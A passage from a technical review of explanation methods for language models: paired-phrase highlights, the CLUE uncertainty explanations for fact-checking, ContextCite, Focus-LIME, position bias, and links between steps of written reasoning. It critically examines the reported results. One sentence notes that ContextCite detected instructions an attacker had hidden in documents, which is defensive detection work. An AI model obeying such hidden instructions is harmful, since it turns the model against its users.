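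Sun and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between automated simulation and human studies. But explanations that help a model may not help people. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, they predicted the model's answers on new texts only slightly better than by guessing, and access to explanations didn't improve their accuracy. This was true even for a linear model, which only adds up word weights, so single-word scores describe it completely. However, applying what they had learned to new texts was a harder task than predicting an answer with its explanation in view.

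### Pairs as cues for written explanations

Explanations can also serve as cues for a model that writes a justification of its answer. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* introduces one such method, G-TEx. It first trains a model to choose an answer and uses attention to extract single tokens, token pairs or span pairs. It then connects the selected tokens in a graph and feeds the graph into an extra layer of the network. Finally, it trains the whole network to produce both an answer and a written explanation.

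To test faithfulness, the researchers made 16 altered versions of each input by inserting random adjectives before nouns. An example counted as unfaithful if, in at least one altered version, the adjective changed the answer but the new explanation didn't mention it. The table shows the percentage of all examples that were unfaithful, so lower is better.

| Dataset and model | No cues | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
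|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, T5 | 17.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 22.5 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.6 |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| ComVE, T5 | 69.0 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| ComVE, BART | 70.5 | 58.3 | 68.1 | 63.8 |
| ComVE, Llama 3.2 1B | 62.6 | 51.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 |

The researchers conclude that pairs work better when the answer depends on relations between two parts of the input, as in e-SNLI, and that single tokens work better otherwise. The e-SNLI results only weakly support this conclusion. With T5, span pairs beat single tokens by one percentage point, but the standard deviation between training runs was one to two points. Token pairs did slightly worse than single tokens with BART, as did span pairs with Llama.

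The differences on ComVE are much larger. In each example, the model must choose which of two statements is against common sense, such as "when it is hot humidity forms" and "when it rains humidity forms". Single tokens reduced unfaithfulness by more than 11 points for all three models. With T5 and Llama, pairs increased unfaithfulness compared with giving no cues. The paper reports that its improvements over the baseline are statistically significant, but the significant change for pairs with T5 was an increase in unfaithfulness.

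In ComVE, the method treats the question as the first part of the input and both statements as the second, and it only links words in different parts. The question is the same in every example, so the links connect each statement to words that carry no information about the answer. The method never links the two statements to each other, although that comparison is more useful. The ComVE result therefore shows that pairs must connect the right parts of the input, not that relations are unimportant in the task.

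The single-token graph also contains pairs, because it links each of the top 30% of tokens to all the others in that group, including tokens in the same text. The test therefore compares a few selected links with all possible links among important words. It doesn't show what happens without any links.

A third dataset, ECQA, contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With T5, unfaithfulness was 24.8% without cues, 22.4% with single tokens, 21.7% with token pairs and 22.5% with span pairs. With BART, unfaithfulness was 100% for every method, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

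Three PhD students also rated 100 explanations from each T5-based version on a scale from 1 to 7. For overall quality on e-SNLI, token pairs scored 6.37, span pairs 6.26, single tokens 6.06 and the version without cues 6.28. On ECQA, span pairs scored 5.63 and the version without cues 5.53. These differences are small, and the raters often disagreed. They judged the quality of the writing, so the ratings don't show whether the explanations helped them understand the model.

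### Studies with people

The most direct evidence that paired phrases help people comes from translation. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) explains a model that scores how closely a sentence and its translation match in meaning. The method first finds phrases that correspond in the two languages. It then tries removing each pair in turn and selects the one whose removal most improves the score, favoring short phrases. It repeats this until the model scores the remaining texts as equivalent or no removal improves the score enough.

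One test compared the highlights with words that people had marked in 418 English and French sentence pairs with small differences in meaning. In the English sentences, the paired highlights had a precision of 58% (the share of highlighted words that people had also marked) and a recall of 61% (the share of marked words that were highlighted). SHAP had a precision of 53% and a recall of 34%, while LIME had 45% and 37%. Random highlights had a recall of 48%, higher than both SHAP and LIME. SHAP and LIME scored each word separately, so they could not directly use the correspondence between the two languages.

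Briakou and colleagues then tested whether the highlights helped people do a task. In the first study, bilingual participants looked for small differences in meaning between translations. Twelve people worked on English and French, and 12 others worked on English and Spanish. For each language pair, 15 of the 50 translations contained a difference, such as "the title of executive producer" becoming "a senior role". Half of the participants saw paired highlights, and the rest saw none.

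| | Without highlights | With paired highlights |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, English and French | 73 | 83 |
| F1 score, English and Spanish | 67 | 80 |
| Agreement between participants (kappa), English and French | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Agreement between participants (kappa), English and Spanish | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The improvements in F1 were significant only at the lenient threshold of p = 0.1, which is understandable with so few participants.

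The second study asked 40 people to find serious errors in English translations of Portuguese texts. Some errors reversed the meaning by changing one or two words, for example from "benefits" to "harms". Participants found 54% of these without highlights and 72% with them, a significant improvement at p = 0.05. For invented, untranslated or mistranslated passages, the increase from 52% to 58% was not significant. Briakou and colleagues suggest that people notice such errors more easily even without highlights because the two texts often differ in length.

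Participants in the two studies found the highlights useful, rating them between 3.8 and 4.2 out of 5. But some complained of many false alarms, and some worried that relying on the highlights would make them miss errors elsewhere in the text.

These studies are good evidence that paired highlights can help people compare texts. They don't show that the pairing itself helped, because the other group saw no highlights, and marking the same words in a single colour might have helped just as much. A study could settle this by comparing three groups: one without highlights, one with marked phrases, and one with the same phrases visibly linked. The participants also didn't have to predict the model's behaviour. Briakou and colleagues told them only that the highlights were AI-generated and indicated differences in meaning, so the results measure performance on the task, not understanding of the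 model.

A newer study by Warren and others (2026) tested written explanations, not highlights, in fact-checking. According to Sun, a co-author, participants decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim and could open two passages of evidence. Sixty-four percent opened both passages for every claim, and participants overall relied on the evidence more than on any other source of information. A test of linked phrases in fact-checking would therefore need to measure whether the links help people who can already read the evidence.

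## Explaining doubt when pieces of evidence conflict

Sources often disagree about a claim, which may leave a model that reads them unsure of its verdict. A user who wants to settle the matter needs to know which statements caused the doubt. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), a study of professional fact-checkers, concludes that explanations must be replicable and verifiable, and must cover uncertainty and missing information. Fact-checkers wanted specific explanations that were easy to check but detailed enough to let them retrace the model's steps, so telling them only that the model is 73% certain would not be enough.

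A model might be given the claim that Winston Churchill once stated "A pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity", along with two passages about the saying. The first passage attributes it to the Rev. F. W. Cole, the president of a church council in Cardiff, and the second calls it Churchill's quote. A highlight might mark "Churchill" and "stated" in the claim, "Cole" and "says" in the first passage, and "Churchill's" and "quote" in the second. As in the running example, the highlight would not show which of these words the model compared. The model's doubt might come from a conflict between the claim and the first passage, or between the two passages. If the second passage were removed, the doubt would remain in the first case but be resolved in the second.

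Scoring whole passages helps only partly. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) kept the claim fixed and applied LIME and SHAP to pieces of evidence instead of words. If one passage gets a positive score and another a negative one, users can see that the two affect the verdict in opposite ways. That may be enough when each passage makes a single statement, but the scores don't show where longer passages conflict. Bussotti and colleagues also left out 233 real-world claims labelled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, 6.5% of one dataset, because none of the models they tested could predict that label.

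### How CLUE works

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLUE, which writes explanations of a model's uncertainty that refer to pairs of phrases that agree or conflict. Unlike G-TEx, CLUE doesn't require training, but it needs access to the model's attention weights.

CLUE measures how uncertain the model is about whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. It converts the logits of these three answers into probabilities and calculates their entropy, using the same formula as for the complexity of explanations. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give 0.95. Entropy is highest, at 1.10, when all three answers are equally likely.

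Entropy doesn't show where the doubt comes from. A model that splits its probability between "supports" and "refutes" can have the same entropy as one that splits it between "supports" and "neutral", although the second split suggests missing evidence more than conflicting evidence. A model can also answer "neutral" with high confidence because its sources conflict, which leaves hardly any uncertainty to explain.

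CLUE extracts phrase pairs between the claim and each of the two passages, and between the passages themselves. It uses the Louvain step described earlier to turn the attention weights of one head in the last layer into these pairs. Because it picks the head that matters most for the verdict rather than for the uncertainty, a highly ranked pair may not contribute to that uncertainty.

CLUE also averages the attention in both directions between two tokens. In decoders, such as the models in these experiments, one direction is always zero, so the average is half the attention in the other direction.

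A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the claim and both passages and labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The table shows the labelled pairs for the Churchill claim, slightly shortened. They come from an example in the prompt that Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used when they ran CLUE for a user study in *Show me the evidence*.

| Texts | Phrases | Relation |
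|---|---|---|
| Claim and first passage | "Winston Churchill once stated" and "says the Rev. F. W. Cole" | Disagree |
| Claim and second passage | "Winston Churchill once stated" and "Winston Churchill's quote" | Agree |
| First and second passage | "says the Rev. F. W. Cole" and "Winston Churchill's quote" | Disagree |

To produce the explanation, CLUE gives the original model the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels, along with three worked examples. The model outputs its verdict, followed by an explanation of how each pair affects its certainty. In the worked example for the Churchill claim, the verdict is "false", and the explanation is that the first passage lowers certainty, the second raises it, and the disagreement between them lowers it overall.

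This example confuses certainty about the claim with certainty about the verdict. Evidence that Cole said the words makes the claim less certain, but it should make the verdict "false" more certain. The explanation is supposed to be about the verdict, so the model learns from an example that reverses the effect of the evidence.

The steered version of CLUE uses the same prompt but also changes the model's attention while the model writes. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weight of every token outside the selected phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. Selected phrases that had 10% of a head's attention before would have about 92% afterwards. Sun and colleagues chose the heads by switching off each one on 300 examples and measuring how much the entropy changed.

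Steering works like a highlight because it treats the selected phrases as one set of tokens. It directs attention to "Cole" and "Churchill" but doesn't indicate which phrase belongs with which, information that only the prompt contains.

### Does the explanation follow the uncertainty?

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 examples from each of two datasets. HealthVer pairs health claims with extracts from scientific papers, and DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking websites with passages from the web. They compared CLUE with a baseline prompt that asked the model to find the important agreements and conflicts itself.

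To measure faithfulness, they inserted random adjectives or adverbs, much as in the test of G-TEx, in 12 different ways per example. They recorded how much the entropy changed, in either direction, and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\mathrm{SD}(\Delta u)}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

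where Δu is the size of the change in entropy, SD is its standard deviation and p is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A positive score means that the explanations tend to mention the words that changed the uncertainty most.

| Dataset and model | Baseline | CLUE, prompted | CLUE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
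| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

The steered version scores highest and the baseline lowest in all six settings, but all the scores are low. Even at the highest, 0.102, whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes. On HealthVer, the prompted version does not score significantly above or below zero, so it avoids the baseline's tendency to mention the wrong words but shows no tendency to mention the right ones.

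Four of the six scores for the steered version are significant at p < 0.01. The test treats all 7,200 altered inputs per dataset as independent, although each group of 12 comes from the same example, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. This matters most for the score of 0.033 on HealthVer.

Sun and colleagues estimate that each 0.01 increase in the score makes an explanation about one percentage point more likely to mention an influential word. This estimate holds only if the explanations mention roughly half of the inserted words. If they mention only 5%, a score of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 4 points instead of 10.

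A more basic limitation is that the test checks which words an explanation mentions but not how it relates them. Suppose the inserted word is "allegedly", before "says the Rev. F. W. Cole". An explanation that mentions "allegedly" gets the same credit whether it describes the phrase as conflicting or agreeing with the claim. Because the test ignores the direction of the entropy change, it also gives the same credit to an explanation that says certainty rose when it fell. The score therefore doesn't depend on the relations and effects on certainty that CLUE adds to a highlight. Sun notes in the 2026 thesis that critics believe such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the explanation and the answer come from the same internal process.

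The comparison also lacks a version of CLUE that receives the same words without pairs, or with the pairs shuffled. The improvement over the baseline could therefore come from showing the model which words to discuss, not from how they are paired. Steering improves the results further, but that gain can't come from the pairing because both versions of CLUE receive the same pairs.

The explanations often left out pairs they were supposed to use and added others. With Qwen, the steered version mentioned 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer and 28% on DRUID, compared with 33% and 20% for the prompted version. The model had added 53% and 20% of the pairs in the steered explanations itself, compared with 68% and 38% in the prompted ones. Steering kept the explanations closer to the supplied pairs in nearly all six settings in the table, but both versions mentioned fewer than half of the pairs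 in every setting.

Sun and colleagues also used a natural language inference model to check whether each explanation entails the predicted verdict. Both versions of CLUE scored higher than the baseline, and the steered version scored between 68% and 85%. Entailment is a strange goal for an explanation of doubt, because a fair account of two conflicting passages shouldn't entail that the claim is false. The measure may therefore reward explanations that play down one side.

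The choice of model had a larger effect than CLUE did. On HealthVer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a version of Qwen trained to reason step by step, scored 0.12 with the baseline prompt, 0.16 with prompted CLUE and 0.18 with steered CLUE. Its baseline score is higher than any CLUE score in the table. It also mentioned more of the supplied pairs, 58% with prompted CLUE and 67% with steered CLUE. All of these models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so how much CLUE would help current models is unknown.

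### What the human ratings show

Twelve people each ranked three explanations for 10 claims, giving 120 rankings. Qwen wrote all the explanations, using the baseline and both versions of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that people ranked CLUE's explanations first about twice as often as the baseline's. Random ranking would produce about the same ratio, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. For overall quality, CLUE came first in 67.8% of rankings, compared with the 66.7% expected by chance.

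The average ranks are more informative. A rank of 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| | Baseline | CLUE, prompted | CLUE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.025 | 1.892 | 1.867 |
| Consistency with the input | 1.875 | 1.783 | 1.817 |
| Lack of redundancy | 2.050 | 1.908 | 1.833 |
| Coverage of important points | 1.967 | 1.775 | 1.758 |
| Overall quality | 1.967 | 1.908 | 1.925 |

Both versions of CLUE did slightly better than the baseline on every criterion, but the raters hardly agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), 18 of the 20 agreement scores were below 0.16.

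Sun and colleagues report that the steered version is more faithful but the prompted version has slightly higher overall quality. They suggest that the steered version follows the extracted phrases more closely, even when those are fragments, while the prompted version can add points that people consider important. Sun writes in the thesis that people rated the prompted version as more helpful, but the table shows the steered version slightly ahead.

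The gap in overall quality is only 0.017, which amounts to a total of two rank positions across all 120 rankings. The steered version was ahead on DRUID but behind on HealthVer. The explanation about fragments is plausible, but these ratings don't establish that people prefer the less faithful version.

### Whose relations are they?

The extracted pairs contain no information about how their phrases are related. The label comes entirely from GPT-4o, which reads the text but has no access to how the other model processed it.

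GPT-4o is fairly accurate at this task. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs from HealthVer and found that 129 (86%) were labeled correctly. In 35 of the pairs, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "is not", or "D" instead of "vitamin D". Incomplete phrases contributed to the most common error, labeling agreeing phrases as unrelated. Of the 21 incorrect labels, 13 appeared in the written explanations.

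But a correct label describes what the text means, which may differ from how the model interpreted it. Suppose the model misreads Cole as quoting Churchill, and so treats the first passage as support for the claim. GPT-4o would still label the pair as a disagreement, so the explanation would look reasonable but describe a conflict that the model did not detect.

Using the same model for labelling doesn't solve this, because the model labels the pairs in response to a separate prompt, and its labels may not reflect how it chose the verdict. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen to explain Qwen's own answers, faithfulness fell from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer and from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID. These scores are still above the baseline, so CLUE's advantage doesn't depend on a stronger model.

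Masking, with entropy as the value function, can test whether a conflict between two passages causes the doubt. The numbers below are invented.

| Visible names | Entropy if the conflict causes the doubt | Entropy if the first passage alone causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "Cole" nor "Churchill's" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Cole" only | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Churchill's" only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
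| Interaction | 0.6 | 0 |

Both models are equally unsure given the full text, and GPT-4o would label the two names as conflicting in both cases. Only the interaction shows that the conflict affects just one model's uncertainty. An even more direct check is to remove the conflict by replacing Cole's name with Churchill's in the first passage. If the conflict caused the doubt, the entropy should fall.

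### What people do when they can read the evidence

Warren and colleagues tested how people use such explanations when they can easily read the evidence themselves. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims from DRUID, each with a model's verdict and certainty. One group saw uncertainty explanations produced with CLUE, another saw explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Everyone could click to open two short passages of evidence. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to accept the model's verdict or decide that it needed more research.

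| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions based partly on evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |
| Accepted the verdict when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted the verdict when it was incorrect | 32% | 39% | 36% |

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any evidence. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked the links at most 28% of the time. Having the passages in the same window probably made the difference, although the fact-checking task may also have encouraged people to read them.

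Written explanations made people less likely to open every passage, perhaps because some found the explanation or a single passage sufficient. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people accepted correct or incorrect verdicts. The two kinds of explanation also didn't differ significantly in usefulness. Warren and colleagues had expected the uncertainty explanations to be more useful, and suggest that access to the evidence made up for the differences between the two kinds.

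The quality of the uncertainty explanations may be another reason. In one example, the model judged false, with 31% certainty, the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. In its explanation, the model cited the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the first passage as agreeing with the claim. But those words come from a headline saying that a professor didn't say this, and the extracted phrase omits the "didn't". The explanation also never mentions the second passage, which directly rejects the claim.

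The model was only 35% certain that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. All three points in the explanation are reasons for greater certainty, so the explanation doesn't account for the doubt. A user would learn more from comparing the passages, since one gives the calories in an average scone and the other gives the calories in the largest.

For at least half of the eight claims, including these two, the uncertainty explanation never compares the two passages. Warren and colleagues lightly edited the explanations by hand, so CLUE's unedited output is unlikely to be clearer. One participant found some explanations "very contradictory and confused". Others said reading an explanation beside the evidence helped them spot errors in the model's logic.

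If people read the passages anyway, a system could show the conflict there by linking "says the Rev. F. W. Cole" in one passage to "Winston Churchill's quote" in the other. Users could check the link at a glance, without relying on a generated paragraph to describe the conflict accurately. They would also notice immediately if a linked phrase was a meaningless fragment or left out a negation.

The study doesn't show whether this would work, because no group saw linked phrases without a written explanation. The raters in the CLUE experiment saw coloured phrases in the claim and passages, but each colour showed which text a phrase came from, not which phrase it was paired with. They also saw the same colours with all three explanations, so we can't tell from their rankings whether the colours helped.

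Links would also not answer one of the participants' main questions, which was whether they could trust the evidence. Warren and colleagues withheld the sources' names to avoid bias, and many participants said this made the evidence hard to trust. Some tried to judge a passage by its style or by whether it contained statistics. When one passage names Cole and another names Churchill, a link can show where they disagree, but readers need to know who wrote each passage, and when, to decide which to believe.

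The passages in the study were short excerpts, so reading both took little effort. Links may be more useful when the conflicting statements are in long documents that few people would read in full.

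## Distant dependencies in long prompts and generated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model is asked where the director of *Glass Harbour* was born, it might write "Ana Lund directed the film. She was born in Velmar. Velmar is in Norway." and then answer "Norway". Each token the model writes becomes part of the input it uses to generate the next one. The answer can therefore depend on the document directly, or indirectly through sentences the model has already written.

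Masking therefore measures different effects depending on whether we keep the written reasoning. If we hide the document's sentence about the director but leave the reasoning in place, we measure the sentence's direct effect on the answer. The answer will probably stay the same, because the reasoning already mentions Norway. If we make the model write its reasoning again without that sentence, we measure the sentence's total effect. The model can't identify the director, and the answer changes.

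Long prompts contain too many pairs of words to score individually, so methods for such prompts usually score larger parts of the text or examine only a small region.

### Scoring sentences with ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score each sentence of a prompt by its effect on a statement in the model's response. Their method deletes each sentence with probability ½ and measures how probable the original statement remains, given the response up to that point. Like LIME, it then fits a weighted sum to the results:

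$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where p is the probability of the statement, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and w_i is the sentence's score. The regression sets weak scores to zero. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, this takes few runs. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention, gradients and text similarity at finding influential sentences in three datasets. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in a document, ContextCite ranked that instruction first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. A single sentence caused the unwanted output in these attacks, so one score per sentence was enough.

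ContextCite keeps or removes whole sentences, so it allows words within a sentence to interact, but it assumes that the effects of different sentences add up on the logit scale. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored single words instead, a weighted sum of their effects predicted the result of removing words less accurately. They suggest that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, or that more words than sentences matter.

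Sentences can interact too. Suppose the logit rises by 1 only if all three sentences about *Glass Harbour* are present. With enough masks and no penalty on the scores, the best weighted sum gives each sentence a score of ¼ and explains 43% of the variation. As with AND and OR earlier, the scores and the percentage are the same if the three sentences instead repeat one fact and any one of them is enough to raise the logit by 1.

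Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated information may break their assumption. If a fact appears five times, only one random mask in 32 hides every copy, on average. More than a third of 32-mask sets would never hide them all, so the fact would appear to have no effect. They recommend checking the fit on extra masks. In the earlier SPEX results, adding pairs clearly improved predictions on HotpotQA, which suggests that interactions between sentences matter in practice.

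ContextCite can also miss indirect effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, which stays visible when ContextCite masks parts of the document. The method may therefore find no source for the age, although the birth year came from the document.

### Narrowing the text before scoring words

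Whole sentences are sometimes too coarse a unit, for example when a lawyer wants to know which words in a contract determined an answer. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first narrows the text with a cheaper model. It uses LIME on that model to score paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then does the same for the sentences inside them. Once the selected text is short enough, it masks individual words there while leaving the rest of the document visible, runs the model being explained, and fits a weighted sum to the results.

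On questions about contracts, removing the 100 words Focus-LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by 0.75 on average. The drop was almost the same (0.76) when GPT-4o did the narrowing itself, so the cheaper model was a good substitute. Ordinary LIME, with 1,000 masks for the full contract, had a reported drop of exactly 0 in every setting. This comparison shows how badly LIME fails on long texts but doesn't measure how much of the relevant evidence Focus-LIME finds.

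Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with passages that legal experts had marked. When they used the scores to select twice as many words as the experts had marked, they captured 91% of the experts' words. The questions were about whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause, so the evidence is often in one place.

Focus-LIME assumes that effects within the selected text add up while the rest stays fixed. Holding the rest fixed can turn an interaction into a single-word effect, as with the fixed claim in the toy models. Suppose page 40 of a contract applies "the law of the Territory", and page 2 defines "the Territory" as Illinois. If the method selects only page 40, "Territory" may get a high score, but the explanation won't include the definition. If it selects both pages, both may get high scores, but the explanation won't link them. Narrowing the text can therefore make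 a weighted sum fit better without explaining how distant parts work together.

### Can highlights show which passage a model used?

Researchers can test highlights more directly if they know where an answer came from. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues set up four such scenarios in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026). The passages contain false statements, so researchers can tell from the answer where it came from. These are the scenarios for the question of where the football club Newport County has its headquarters:

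| Scenario | Passages | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One that places the club in Ankara | Ankara (passage) or Newport (memory) |
| Irrelevant | One that places a wrestling company in Santiago | Santiago (passage) or Newport (memory) |
| Double-conflicting | Two that place the club in Ankara and Calgary | Ankara (first passage) or Calgary (second) |
| Mixed | The wrestling passage and the Ankara passage | Santiago (first passage) or Ankara (second) |

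The study compared leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, the weights of one attention head in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight. It used examples from four datasets (Fakepedia, World Capital, CounterFact and ConflictQA) and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models).

MechLight calculates how much each attention head adds directly to the logits of the two candidate answers. If a head adds 3 to "Ankara" and 0.5 to "Newport", its score for "Ankara" is 2.5. The method picks the head that most favours the answer the model gave and uses its attention weights as the highlight. This avoids choosing a head that attends strongly to a passage but has little influence on the answer. However, later layers can cancel the head's contribution, and the method requires two known candidate answers.

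The table shows two results for the conflicting scenario. The first is how much the five highest scores in the passage reduce uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The second is the average of 1 divided by the answer token's rank, so it equals 1 if that token always ranks first.

| | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
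| Uncertainty removed | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% | 16.5% |
| Ranking of the answer token | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 | 0.345 |

With two passages, the best method, MechLight, removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and leave-one-out removed 17.9%. MechLight has an advantage in this test because it chooses a different head depending on which source the answer came from, so its scores may reveal the source partly through that choice.

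Sun and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and attention provide no value for showing how models use context, which is too strong for Integrated Gradients. It was poor at identifying the source, but almost as good as MechLight at finding the answer token. Sun and colleagues approximated the integral with 10 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that the method's inventors recommend, so some of its weakness may come from the approximation.

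All the methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. Each answer in these scenarios comes mainly from one source, so the evaluation doesn't test whether highlights work when a model has to combine two passages. It also doesn't cover written reasoning.

### Position bias

When the prompt contained two long passages, every method also favoured one position. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the second passage, and attention and MechLight the first, even when the answer came from the other passage. The pattern remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages.

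Models can be sensitive to position, so a highlight that favours one passage may partly reflect the model's own behaviour. But the two groups of methods erred in opposite directions on the same models. The models' sensitivity to position can't explain both errors, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) studied such biases with texts that contained nothing to learn. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, such as sequences of full stops and commas, and recorded which token each of six highlight methods ranked first. Over many texts, an unbiased method should rank each position first equally often. They measured how far each method departed from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for the kinds of token ranked first.

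On the sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. Across the three artificial datasets, ModernBERT usually had less position bias than BERT but more word bias. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, although two models are too few to show that reducing one bias generally increases the other. The method whose choice of positions differed most from the other methods' was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset.

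These experiments don't fully separate the effects of the method from those of the model, because a network trained on random labels may still give some positions more influence. In a more natural test, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each described a cause and an effect, in all six possible orders. Both models classified these texts almost perfectly, but the highlights for BERT still slightly favoured the last sentence.

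Position bias and missing interactions are separate problems. The exact Shapley values for model A have no position bias, since they depend only on the model's outputs, but they don't show that "women" goes with "men". In a table of pair scores, every score that involves the first passage could be half what it should be. The table would still show which words the model matched, but it would understate the first passage's importance. Swapping the passages can reveal a position bias but not a missing interaction.

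### Links between steps of reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how sentences in a model's written reasoning affect later sentences. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason step by step, on 10 difficult mathematics problems. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

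Their first method has the model write the rest of the solution again, 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, it keeps only the solutions in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning. For a later sentence F, the importance of sentence S is

P(F appears | S is kept) − P(F appears | S is replaced).

If F appears in 70% of solutions with S and 20% of those without it, the importance of S to F is 0.5. This is a total effect, because everything after S can change. The method can also compare final answers. Sentences that made a plan or questioned an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

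The second method looks for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences that express planning, doubt or checking. The method shows which sentences receive attention from many later ones, but it isn't designed to find links between particular pairs of sentences.

The third method does produce such links. It leaves the text unchanged but prevents all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measures how much the model's predictions change for each token of a later sentence. The measure is KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Bogdan and colleagues describe the result as a direct effect, but the model's internal representations of the sentences in between can also change, so the measurement may include some indirect effects.

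In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first considered 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. The third method linked sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its first answer, to sentence 43, where it noticed the discrepancy, and to sentence 66, where it explained the mistake. A list of important sentences would not show these connections.

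The evidence for such links is still limited. The results of the first and third methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the methods measure different things and the first one is noisy. But the two methods often give different results about which links are strong, especially distant ones.

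*ReasoningFlow* (2026) adds to this concern. It found that the third method's scores predicted relations expressed in the text of the reasoning no better than choosing the nearest sentences did. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also found that the strongest dependencies were between nearby steps, although some kinds of training preserved larger effects at long distances. A distant link should therefore be compared with other links of the same length, since even one that is strong for its length will look weak beside shorter ones.

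These links also don't show which earlier sentences mattered together. Sentence 66 might depend on both the first answer and the later discrepancy, or either might be enough. To find out, researchers would have to block the two separately and together. Testing every pair among 144 sentences would take about 10,300 runs, each covering all later sentences. The KL divergence is unsuitable for this comparison because it is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence made a later one more or less likely. The log-probability of the later sentence would work better.

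*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes the related criticism that the KL divergence doesn't measure the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote. Its method, AttriCoT, fits equations that relate each step to the earlier ones and can mask several steps at once. This helps with redundant steps, but if the equations are linear, each earlier step still gets a separate weight and the interactions between them remain hidden.

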